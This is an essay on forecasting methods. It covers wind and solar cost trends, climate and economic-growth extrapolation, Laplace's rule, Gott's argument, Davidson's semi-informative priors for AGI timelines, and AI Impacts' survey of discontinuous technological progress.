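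Baumgärtner and Farmer also show why one technology may need two assumptions. They split the costs of wind and solar power into parts. For solar, the panels and the rest of the installation have both become cheaper by about 12% a year since 1990. For wind, turbines have become cheaper by 4% a year, but the rest of the installation has not, probably because larger turbines are harder to put up. As turbines get cheaper, the unchanging cost of the rest makes up more of the total. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never to fall below about $35, while solar power falls to about $8. Extending the trend in total wind costs would miss this floor. It has a better basis than the floors Way and colleagues criticised, because it comes from decades of data on a component that has not become cheaper.

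The same paper checks about 570 newer scenarios for solar investment costs, and more than 85% of them are still above its median forecast. This time the slope is about right, but the starting costs are out of date. Correcting them closes most of the gap.

Solar power is now a test of the growth assumption. Additions in 2025 were 634 GW, about a quarter of the stock at the end of the year, so the industry was in nearly the same position as the country with 100 units. (The ratio is approximate because the two figures come from different agencies.) Ten more years of constant additions would bring the stock to about 8,700 GW, and ten years at a constant growth rate would bring it to about 52,000 GW. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates wind and solar would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth must slow before then.

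Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the IEA expects solar additions of 547 GW in 2026, the first fall in more than a decade. China has made its wind and solar producers sell at market prices, which are much lower than the prices they used to get. Assuming constant growth would have given about 860 GW for the year, while assuming constant additions would have given 634 GW, which is much closer to the IEA's forecast. The research firm BloombergNEF forecast 649 GW in August and has since cut that to 556 GW.

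The agency's current forecasts are nearly flat again, at 3,600 GW of additions between 2026 and 2031, or roughly 600 GW a year (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). Similar forecasts were far too low for two decades, which is a reason to doubt these. But the assumption now has some evidence behind it. Several large markets are near saturation, grid operators switch panels off for more hours, and solar power sells for less. One flat year cannot show whether growth in additions has ended or only paused, and the cost forecasts depend on the answer. If deployment slows, Wright's law implies solar power at $12 to $15 per megawatt-hour in 2050 instead of $8.

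### Global temperature

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, two of the three people who proposed the golden rule of forecasting, also defended a no-change forecast for the climate. In *Validity of Climate Change Forecasting for Public Policy Decision Making*, Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009) argued that no change was the right benchmark because global temperature varies irregularly on every time scale and its variations in the late 1900s were not unusual. When they tested the no-change forecast on the historical record, its average error was 0.18°C at twenty years and 0.24°C at fifty.

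Green and colleagues compared a no-change forecast of temperature with the warming of 0.03°C a year that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had projected in 1992. The two forecasts were about equally accurate for 1992 to 2008, but sixteen years was too short a period to show which was better. For a longer test, they applied the same warming rate to 1851 to 1975, where its errors were more than seven times as large as those of the no-change forecast.

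They chose that period because they considered it analogous to the IPCC's scenario of exponential growth in carbon dioxide, but the analogy is weak. The concentration of carbon dioxide rose from about 285 to 331 parts per million in those 124 years, and from about 356 to 424 in the 32 years after 1992. In proportional terms, which is roughly what matters for warming, the later rise was more than four times as fast. Nobody had projected warming of 0.03°C a year for the earlier period. The test shows that no change was a good forecast while the cause of warming was weak, but this is little guide to a period when it was strong.

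When Green and Armstrong first made their case, climate scientists at RealClimate objected in *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast* (2007) that the two had inferred the IPCC's projections must be wrong because they were not "scientific forecasts".

The no-change forecast has performed poorly since. In NASA's record, 2007 was 0.66°C warmer than the average for 1951 to 1980, and 2024 was 1.28°C warmer. A no-change forecast made from 2007 was about 0.6°C too low after seventeen years, more than three times the average error its defenders had found at twenty years. A forecast that added 0.03°C a year would have been about 0.1°C too low. El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, raised the 2024 figure and so makes the trend look slightly better by comparison, but it accounts for only a small part of the gap.

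In 1975, someone looking only at the temperature series could reasonably have forecast no change. The reason to abandon that forecast came from carbon dioxide measurements and the physics that predicted the effect of more carbon dioxide. The formula that compares drift with noise cannot provide such a reason because it assumes that the drift stays constant.

### Economic growth

Forecasters of long-run economic growth disagree about which record to extend. Output per person in the United States is one of the steadiest economic series, having grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, through two world wars, electrification and the computer. Another 25 years of growth at 2% would raise it by 64%.

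Other writers extrapolate from a longer record. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. Within each mode, output doubled at a steady pace, roughly a hundred times faster than in the one before. From this evidence, which he called weak, he concluded that another mode might begin within a century, with output doubling in days.

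In a 2020 paper for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted one continuous curve in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. The growth rate is g = aY^B, where Y is output and B is above zero. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and output becomes infinite after 1/(B × g) years, where g is today's growth rate. With B at 0.5 and growth at 3%, that is 67 years. Roodman's own fit, to data going back to 10,000 BC, gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output. He did not believe output would become infinite, but took the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable. He also noted that growth in recent decades had been slower than his curve predicted.

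Tom Davidson, also for Open Philanthropy, asked in 2021 what could cause such an acceleration. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke when richer people began to have fewer children. AI that could do the work of researchers would restore it, because an economy can use its output to build more machines. Davidson therefore considered what he called explosive growth, at least 30% a year, a serious possibility within this century.

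Critics first question the early data. Figures for the ancient world are largely guesses about population multiplied by an assumed income near subsistence, so a smooth curve through them may reflect the compilers' assumptions. Ben Garfinkel, in a 2020 essay on whether economic history points towards a singularity, argued that the evidence fits a long period of slow growth followed by one jump, the Industrial Revolution, at least as well as it fits steady acceleration. The last half-century is also evidence against acceleration. World output growth has fallen from about 5% a year in the 1960s to an average nearer 3% since, and population growth has fallen from a little over 2% a year to under 1%.

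Assuming steady 2% growth also has a weakness. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors calculated in 2020 that keeping the density of computer chips doubling on schedule took eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If that holds more widely, growth has stayed level only because research effort kept rising.

In Hanson's version, the longer record contains two changes of growth mode, farming and industry, which is a tiny sample for estimating the size or date of another. The 150 years of steady growth are a much larger sample, but they all fall within one mode and contain little information about when it might end. The acceleration reading is better at showing that growth rates can change greatly than at forecasting when they will. It gives a forecaster reason to raise the upper end of the forecast range, but little reason to move the middle.

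Economists' recent forecasts stay close to the trend. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Forecasting Research Institute; Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, of 401 members of the public, 69 prominent economists, 38 superforecasters and 52 specialists who work in the AI industry or on AI policy. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5% a year, somewhat above the 1.7% to 2.0% in official and private forecasts. Yet the average economist gave a 61% chance to at least moderate AI progress by 2030, which the survey defined to include machines doing almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days.

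The researchers also asked about a scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks and did them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. In that scenario, economists forecast growth of 3.5% in 2050. Over 25 years, growth of 2.5% a year makes an economy 1.9 times as large, 3.5% makes it 2.4 times as large, and 30% about 700 times.

Forecasts elsewhere range widely. Karger and colleagues review several, including two from 2025. The Wharton Budget Model estimated that AI will raise the level of US output by 1.5% by 2035, and the OECD estimated that it could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. At the high end, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds to explosive growth by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labour is developed.

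The economists surveyed disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI would become. Part of that disagreement involves the same arithmetic as the cost of wind power. If AI makes some kinds of work very cheap and leaves others as they were, spending shifts towards the others, and their slow growth holds back the total. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Growth then stays near its old rate even with very capable AI, unless AI can do nearly all kinds of work. The survey's rapid scenario describes AI that comes close to this, so a forecast of 3.5% growth in that scenario relies heavily on slow adoption, regulation and other obstacles.

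Economists gave historical base rates as one reason for staying near the trend. To the extent that they relied on those rates, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the record of steady growth, which was Scott Alexander's point about the rock. Their arguments about bottlenecks and slow adoption are separate evidence.

### Rules for choosing

The simplest check is to calculate the forecast from each plausible version of "no change" at the horizon that matters. If the forecasts all lead to the same decision, the forecaster can put off choosing a version. If they differ by a factor of five, as 350 and 1,776 do, the result depends mostly on which version is chosen, and the forecaster should state that choice before giving any number.

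The next step is to split the quantity into parts that have behaved differently and compare drift with noise in each. The forecast then continues the trend in parts with strong, long-lived drift and assumes a constant level for the others. It also helps to look at similar technologies that stopped improving, because collections of impressive trends tend to omit them. If the forecast period is longer than the historical record, the forecast needs a damped trend or a much wider range.

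The forecaster then asks what has kept the quantity moving and whether that will last. Rising carbon dioxide was a reason to expect temperature to leave its old range. Market saturation is a reason to expect solar growth to slow, and the fall in birth rates removed one cause of accelerating growth. A forecaster who cannot name any cause can still extend the record, but should trust the extrapolation less over long horizons.

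| What continues | What speaks for it | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| A level | Needs no estimate of drift; recovers at once from a lasting jump | Misses keep falling on the same side |
| A trend | Has a good record for the costs of improving technologies | A ceiling is near, or one part has stopped improving |
| A growth pattern | Allows for changes in the growth rate, which a trend forecast rules out | The latest decades do not fit it, or it rests on very few changes |

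Repeated errors in the same direction are the most useful sign, because a forecaster can watch for them as results come in. If one forecast is too low, it may only need a new starting point, but if five in a row are too low, the problem is more likely to be the slope.

Sometimes the evidence does not favour either of two assumptions. A forecaster who thinks constant additions and constant growth equally likely should not report the average, 1,063 units, which neither assumption implies. It is more honest to give both outcomes with their probabilities, and to say which values of next year's figure would favour one assumption over the other.

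## Turning a record without the event into a probability

A forecaster who has years of measurements can extrapolate from them. When an event has never happened, the only record is the number of years without it, and the no-change forecast is 0%. That is a poor forecast for anything that could happen, so the forecaster needs a way to turn a record such as seventy years without the event into a probability above zero.

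### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to turn a record in which an event has never happened into a probability in the 18th century, when he asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to a yearly record, his method treats each year as a trial and assumes that the event has the same chance, p, in every trial. Because p is unknown, Laplace started by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

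For any given p, the chance of n years in a row without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all the possible values of p gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

By the same calculation, the chance of n + m years without the event is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance of m more years without the event, once n have passed:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 70 years without the event, the chance of ten more without it is 71/81, or 87.7%, so the chance that it happens within those ten years is 12.3%.

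The result also follows without calculus. A ball lands at random on a line of length 1, and its distance from the left end represents p. Then 70 more balls land at random, and the event happens whenever one lands to the left of the first. If none does, the first ball is the leftmost of 71. It will still be the leftmost after ten more drops if the leftmost of all 81 balls is among those 71, and the chance of that is 71/81.

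Laplace's starting assumption, that all yearly chances of the event are equally likely, is less neutral than it looks. A yearly chance of 6.7% gives an even chance over ten years, so the assumption implies a 93% probability that the event is more likely than not to happen in any given decade. Mayo (2021) makes the general point in *Mayo Casualties of O-Bayesianism and Williamson response* that a prior can be uninformative about a quantity expressed one way and informative about the same quantity expressed another way.

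The British statistician Harold Jeffreys devised priors that avoid this problem. For yes-or-no trials, his prior puts more weight on p near 0 and near 1, since many things almost always happen or almost never do. Laplace's rule works as if the forecaster had seen two trials before the record began, one with the event and one without, and Jeffreys' prior works as if there had been half a trial of each kind. After n years without the event, Jeffreys' prior gives a chance of 1/(2n + 2) that it happens in the next year, about half of Laplace's 1/(n + 2). After a 70-year record without the event, it gives a 6.4% chance that the event happens within the next ten years.

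### Gott's argument and the Lindy effect

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached nearly the same number as Laplace by a different method, published in *Nature* in 1993. *A grim reckoning* (Gott, 1997) describes his visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He had no reason to think he had come at a special time, so he gave himself a 50% chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's life. If a quarter of its life was over, the Wall would last another three times its current age, and if three quarters was over, it would last another third of its current age. He therefore told a friend that the Wall had an even chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

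Gott's argument gives something a 1/(1 + Y) chance of lasting at least another Y times its present age. The formula can also apply to a 70-year absence of an event. Ten more years is a seventh of 70, so the absence has a 7/8 chance of lasting that long, which leaves a 12.5% chance that the event happens in those ten years.

Gott tested his rule on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows running on the day his 1993 paper came out. By 1997, 36 had closed, all within his 95% range, which runs from 1/39 of the past duration to 39 times it. That range is so wide that it is hard to miss. For a 70-year absence, it runs from less than two years to 2,730 years. Gott also applied the rule to the 313 world leaders in power that day, and in *Space Longevity* he reports a success rate of 94.55%, with one case undecided. A rate near 95% is expected for everyone in office on an arbitrary date, since some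 will be near the start of their time and some near the end, but it does not make the forecast for any one leader a good one. The rule would give a US president who has served seven years an even chance of serving seven more, although the Constitution allows only one more.

The physicist Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, gives the example of a woman celebrating her 50th birthday. Gott's rule gives her a one-in-two chance of passing 100 and a one-in-three chance of passing 150. Caves traces the mistake to a missing step. That an observer has arrived at a random moment in something's life does not establish how long that life is, unless the observer also has a prior over lifetimes. Gott's rule requires one that gives equal weight to every tenfold range, so that a lifetime of one to ten years is as likely as one of ten to a hundred. (Statisticians also name this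 prior after Jeffreys, but it is not the one for yes-or-no trials.)

Gott would not use his rule at a friend's wedding, because the guests have come to see the marriage begin, and he accepts that life tables predict a person's lifespan better. The wedding exception matters for technologies because people usually ask when a machine will arrive after something has made it seem closer, so they are not asking at a random moment. Gott also applied the rule to the survival of the human species, which raises a further problem, since nobody can look back on a record that ended in extinction.

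The Lindy effect is the same idea under another name. Comedians who met at Lindy's, a New York delicatessen, held that a show that had run for two weeks would last another two, and one that had run for two years would last another two years. People now say this of books, ideas and technologies, and a long absence can be expected to persist in the same way. In mathematical form, the chance that something of age n lasts another m years is

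(n/(n + m))^α,

where α sets how fast things of this kind die out. Gott's rule is the case α = 1, and Jeffreys' prior comes very close to α = ½. The comedians' version is ambiguous. If a show of a given age has an even chance of running as long again, α is 1. If the average further run equals the run so far, α is 2, and the chance that a 70-year absence ends within ten years rises to 23%.

### What counts as a trial

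Dividing a long record more finely makes little difference. With months as trials, Laplace's rule gives 120/961, or 12.5%, instead of the 12.3% it gives with years. It matters much more whether the forecaster counts time or effort. Suppose the number of researchers working on a machine has grown by about 7% a year for 70 years. The total work done then doubles about every decade, so if that growth continues, the next ten years will contain about as much work as the past seventy. If each year of one researcher's work is a trial, the same record gives a chance of about 50% that the event happens in those ten years.

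| Method, applied to 70 years without the event | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|
| Jeffreys' prior, trials are years | 6% |
| Laplace's rule, trials are years | 12% |
| Gott's rule | 12.5% |
| Lindy effect, average further life equals age | 23% |
| Laplace's rule, trials are researcher-years, effort growing 7% a year | 50% |

Each researcher-year may not deserve equal weight. If the chance of success depends on proportional increases, so that going from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,010 counts as much as going from 10,000 to 10,100, then steady exponential growth supplies the same number of trials every year and the probability returns to about 12%. The economic evidence mostly favours this version, because in many fields, including computer chips, research effort has grown exponentially while progress has stayed roughly steady.

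The probability also depends on the chosen starting date. The mathematician Peter Shor published the algorithm that would let a quantum computer break RSA-2048 in 1994. Counting the 32 years since then, Laplace's rule gives a 23% chance of a code-breaking machine within ten years. Counting from 1981, when the physicist Richard Feynman proposed simulating nature with quantum machines, it gives 18%. But devices in the 1990s had only a few qubits and could not have broken the code. If only the last ten years count as real attempts, the figure is 48%. Specialists' average estimates for the same period, 28% to 49%, largely overlap with the range produced by changing only the starting date.

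### Whether the past trials are like the future ones

All of these rules assume some version of exchangeability, which the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti made precise in the 1930s. A series of trials is exchangeable for a forecaster if the order of the results doesn't affect their probability, so a single success in a decade is as likely to come in year 3 as in year 9. De Finetti proved that someone who regards an infinite series of yes-or-no trials as exchangeable must reason as if each trial had the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule follows if the forecaster also adopts his uniform prior for that chance.

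Exchangeability fails for a person's survival because a year at 90 is more dangerous than a year at 20. It also fails for most inventions, though less predictably. Engineers learn from their failures, which should raise the chance of success from one year to the next, but they may also try the easiest approaches first, which should lower it.

A machine that needs several breakthroughs is a simple case of the first kind. Its chance of arriving is very low when all of them are missing and climbs as they accumulate, so early failures are poor evidence about later years. Knowledge of the missing breakthroughs can matter more than the length of the record. Suppose researchers have worked for 64 years on a machine that still lacks one breakthrough, and Laplace's rule gives that breakthrough a 20% chance within the next 16 years. If the machine instead lacks three such breakthroughs, and success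 with one doesn't change the chances of the others, the chance of getting all three in time is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

### Which regularity to extend

David Hume argued in the 18th century that any justification for expecting the future to resemble the past is circular. The usual justification is that the expectation has been right before, but past success supports it only if we already expect the future to resemble the past. Laplace's rule does not avoid this problem, because its assumption that p stays constant is a form of the same expectation.

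Bertrand Russell gave the best-known illustration in 1912, with a chicken whose owner feeds it every day until he wrings its neck. After 200 mornings, Laplace's rule would give the chicken a 201/202 chance, or 99.5%, of being fed again, and this estimate would be highest on the morning he killed it. The chicken needed to know why the man was feeding it, which no number of feedings could show.

Nelson Goodman's puzzle, from the 1950s, is harder to answer. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations support the forecast that emeralds first examined after that date will be green and the forecast that they will be blue. Goodman's answer was that people should extend descriptions they have used successfully in earlier forecasts, which include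 "green" but not "grue".

This solves the grue problem but still leaves technology forecasters with a choice, because "no machine has ever done this" and "the machines get better every year" both describe things that have often continued. A record of absence up to the end of 2033 fits "it will never arrive" and "it will arrive in 2034" equally well. Forecasters can't tell which is right by counting the years, because every technology now in use was absent until it arrived. They have to look at causes, such as whether anybody is working on the machine, whether known physics permits it and whether its parts are improving.

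### Semi-informative priors for AI

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), written for Open Philanthropy, is the fullest attempt to repair the rule for a technology. Davidson applies it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI. Since then, this person has learned only how much time has passed, how many researchers and how much computing power went into AI each year, and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by 2036.

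Given 64 years of failure by 2020, Laplace's rule puts the probability of AGI in the next 16 years at 16/81, or about 20%. Davidson rejected that answer because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% in the first ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with one-month trials. These probabilities are far too high for the start of an ambitious research project, and starting too high leaves the estimate too high even after 64 years of failure.

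He therefore replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability, 1/N, that reflects how hard such projects usually are. He also added a setting, v, for how strongly the forecaster holds on to it. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

1/(N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1, and Jeffreys' prior is N = 2 and v = ½. To choose N, Davidson listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, which took a median of 75 years, and corrected for having picked only successes. He also considered how rarely any technology transforms work and society, how many such technologies the world could plausibly expect in a decade, and how long well-known mathematical conjectures take to resolve (about a 1-in-170 chance each year). He settled on a first-year probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, and called all of these arguments fairly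 weak.

With N = 300 and v = 1, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%. Laplace's rule would give the same answer for a record of 362 years without AGI, but only 64 of those years are real, and the other 298 come from the choice of N. At N = 1000, the real record lowers the estimate only from 1.6% to 1.5%. Davidson likewise concluded that a person who thinks AGI by 2036 has a 1% chance cannot be relying on the decades of failure, and must have believed from the beginning that AGI would take many centuries.

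He then used two other definitions of a trial. One was a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, which he assumed were growing by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. The other was a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
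| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Davidson's weighted mixture | 1% | 8% | 18% |

*Chance of AGI by 2036, as estimated at the end of 2020.*

Davidson's mixture of models puts a 10% to 20% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and he reduced the weight of any model that had given AGI a high chance of arriving before 2020. The mixture gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%. He also tested a start date of 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always wanted to automate their work. If every year since then counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 0.2%, but if years are weighted by how much technology advanced in each, it rises back to about 3%.

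One objection to Davidson's report, which he discusses in his reply to two reviewers, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, is that AI research is not a series of independent attempts with a constant chance of success. He responded by testing models in which AGI needs several separate achievements. When he gave them the same chance of success over the first hundred years as his original model, their yearly chances after about fifty years were within a factor of two of the original's. That result depends on the forecaster not knowing how many steps remain. If several independent steps are known to be missing, the chance can fall by a factor of 25 or more, as with the three breakthroughs.

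Another reviewer objected to using a single probability because it cannot distinguish a coin that someone knows is fair from one they know nothing about. Mixing several versions of the model only partly solves this. The economist Robin Hanson opened his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting papers that state their assumptions at the outset with papers whose readers have to dig for them. In the comments on *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, a later guide to the model, one reader called the model useless because no clear "first trial" ever took place. The reply was that the first-trial probability has the most influence on the result, which is true but hardly answers someone who doubts that there was a first trial.

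Davidson made his forecast in early 2021 and calculated in advance how it should change if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years would remain. As of December 2026, nobody has built AGI by his definition, so his model now implies roughly 4.6%.

Some of his inputs went out of date much sooner. His cautious assumption was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computing. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than that. The model treats a tenfold increase in computing power as 231 trials of 1% each, and if AGI does not result, all of them count as failures, however much better the new system is than the old one. The model's estimate for 2036 has therefore gone down since 2021, even though AI systems have become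 far more capable.

Davidson excluded evidence about capabilities because he wanted a number that a forecaster could hold before looking at that evidence. He acknowledged that for some people it would be the most important evidence.

### A weak starting point or disguised ignorance?

Caves objected that Gott's rule ignores the work of gathering information about a thing and finding out what governs it. Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) criticises the general practice of deriving precise probabilities from very little data. Mayo worries that people who use a default prior may wrongly think it is safe. The defence is that the number is only a starting point, and that a forecaster who refuses to write one down still has one in mind, usually chosen with less care.

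We can work out how much a record establishes without using a prior. If the yearly chance of an event is 0.1%, seventy years without it are 93% likely. If the yearly chance is 1%, they are 49% likely, and if it is 4.2%, they are 5% likely. Over the next ten years, those yearly chances amount to about 1%, 10% and 35%. The record is therefore good evidence against a ten-year chance much above a third, but it barely distinguishes 1% from 10%, since the likelihood ratio between them is less than 2. Laplace's rule gives 12%, and its prior determines where that estimate falls within the range the record leaves open.

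This supports the critics when somebody presents 12% as a finding, especially with decimal places. It supports the defenders on the narrower point that a long record does not justify a probability near zero. The rule is a quick way to correct somebody who thinks it does, or somebody who makes the opposite mistake of confidently forecasting that a technology will arrive next year when it has been about to arrive for decades.

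A starting estimate has little influence only if people are willing to revise it. One critic of Open Philanthropy suspected that grant-makers were giving Davidson's report far too much weight in judging when AGI might come. Such an estimate should matter little when there is good evidence. A forecaster who starts at 12% and meets evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 should move to about 58%, and one who starts at 6% should move to about 39%. The choice between Laplace and Jeffreys makes roughly as much difference as one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, and for most technologies anyone who looks can find stronger evidence than that.

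Davidson advises against using the method when a forecaster can measure what fraction of the way a project has come and how fast it is progressing, as with the number of transistors on a chip. Quantum computing is an intermediate case, because engineers can measure qubits and error rates, but estimates of how many qubits a code-breaking machine needs keep changing. In this case, the 23% from Laplace's rule is mainly useful as a check. A forecaster who says 2% or 90% should be able to name something about the machines that accounts for the difference.

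## Estimating how often technological trends break

Laplace's rule deals with events that have never happened, but most technologies also have a record of past measurements. A forecaster who extends the trend in those measurements needs to know how often such trends have suddenly broken. The largest attempt to find out comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. Its researchers spent about five years collecting cases of technologies that seemed to have jumped ahead, and measured each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equaled.

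### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions, many of them from a public appeal with a bounty, and kept those for which they could find data. For each new record they worked out how fast the technology had been improving, and how long it would have taken to get there at that rate. Suppose the last record, five years ago, was 600 units and the trend was two units a year. A new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units are worth 100 years of progress and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. In symbols it is

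(new − last)/r − t,

where r is the yearly rise and t the years since the last record. For a quantity that grows by a steady percentage, the calculation uses logarithms:

ln(new/last)/g − t,

where g is the yearly growth rate.

Nuclear weapons show how large the result can be. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. The figure was 0.5 for gunpowder in about the year 800 and 1.85 for the best chemical explosive of 1942, so g was about 0.00115, or 0.115% a year. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 had a relative effectiveness of about 4,500. The natural logarithm of 4,500/1.85 is 7.8, and dividing by g gives roughly 6,800 years of progress at the earlier rate.

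AI Impacts called a jump moderate if it equalled at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equalled at least a hundred. A researcher then judged whether the jump was "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point fell well outside it. Many jumps failed this check because the earlier data were sparse or noisy.

### Ten events, and why other totals are larger

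*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that ten events produced a large, robust jump in at least one trend, and another five produced a moderate, robust jump.

| Event | Record it broke | Jump reported (years) | Jump if growth was exponential (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | 416 | 416 |
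| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | 200 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | 12 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | 60 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | 100 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | 132 | 54 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | 6,800 | 6,800 |
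| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | 500 | 28 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | 34 |

*The last column applies the logarithmic formula to the same records.*

Grace gives the number of trends as 37 at the start of her post and 38 at the end. The project's main page, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), uses 38 and reports much larger totals of 88 jumps from 63 events. The two accounts agree once events and jumps are counted separately. The 63 events are the ten large robust ones, the five moderate robust ones, and 48 that stood out less clearly from their trends. One event can break several records. Djoser counts as three jumps because the researchers tracked three overlapping measures of height, and the Great Eastern and the 1919 flight count as two each. The other seven large robust events produced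 one jump each, for a total of 14 large robust jumps in 12 of the 38 trends (32%).

### Whether anyone could have seen them coming

Until 1858 the fastest message from New York to London went by ship and took more than a week. Nobody could have predicted the transatlantic cable from records of ship speeds. But telegraphs had worked on land since the 1840s, an undersea cable had joined England and France since 1851, and the first attempt to cross the Atlantic had publicly failed in 1857. Someone following telegraphy had good reason to expect a sudden drop in message times. The date of that drop was much harder to forecast. The 1858 cable failed within weeks, and a lasting one took eight more years, partly because investors had lost confidence.

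The cable was also slow. Queen Victoria's 98-word message took 16 hours to send, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). By Grace's estimate, a ship would have been quicker for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no break of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015 in a different measure, the amount of information a line can carry multiplied by the distance. The page carries a warning about uncorrected errors, but its compilers think this conclusion still holds.

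The intercontinental missile is the most predictable of the ten. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed when the engines stop. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the greatest range is v²/g, where v is that speed and g is here the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Crossing 2,600 kilometres of ocean takes about 5 kilometres per second, or roughly 7,000 knots measured along the ground. The fastest aircraft to have crossed by 1945 averaged 288 knots. Any rocket able to cross therefore had to beat that record by a factor of more than twenty. Grace points out that anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aircraft could have forecast the jump and its rough size before such a missile flew.

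The 1919 nonstop flight across the Atlantic fits the same pattern, since aircraft had been gaining speed for years before any had the range to cross. Quantum computers may follow it too, because the largest number they can usefully factor could stay tiny for years while their qubits steadily improve, then rise quickly once the machines can correct their own errors. Progress in the qubits is therefore a better guide for forecasters than the largest number factored.

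Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance below some threshold temperature, improved with much less warning. The record threshold rose from 4 kelvin (K, degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to 23 K in 1973, and many physicists took the leading theory to rule out anything much above 30 K. In 1986 two researchers found superconductivity at about 35 K in a ceramic. *The battle of High Temperature Superconductivity* (2015) says almost no physicist would have bet on that kind of material. The next year a related compound reached 93 K. *Hole-Doped Cuprate High Temperature Superconductors* (2015), an account from inside the physicist Paul Chu's group, dates the first unstable signs above 70 K to 25 November 1986 and the stable result to 30 January 1987. Specialists therefore had about two months' notice of a large jump that no one could have predicted by extending the temperature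 record.

The record of explosives gave no warning of nuclear weapons either. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) notes that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT. The only useful warning came from physics, after the discovery of fission in late 1938. In these five cases, three jumps were visible in the progress of a rival technology and two depended on new science. Five hand-picked cases are too few to estimate how common each kind of jump is, but they suggest looking for warnings in rival technologies and new science.

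### How the choice of curve changes the answer

The Great Eastern was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no complete data on the largest ships of each period, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships instead. Assuming exponential growth, the Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of the trend in cargo capacity and 407 years ahead in weight.

The warships' sizes fit another curve better, though. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) models their cargo capacity as

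(1/(c × year + d))^(1/3),

where c and d are constants fitted to the data. This is a hyperbola, in which growth keeps speeding up until size becomes infinite, here in about 1869. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 years early by capacity and 13 by weight. It could hardly have been more, because the curve allowed a ship of any size by 1869. David Roodman's curve for the world economy has the same feature.

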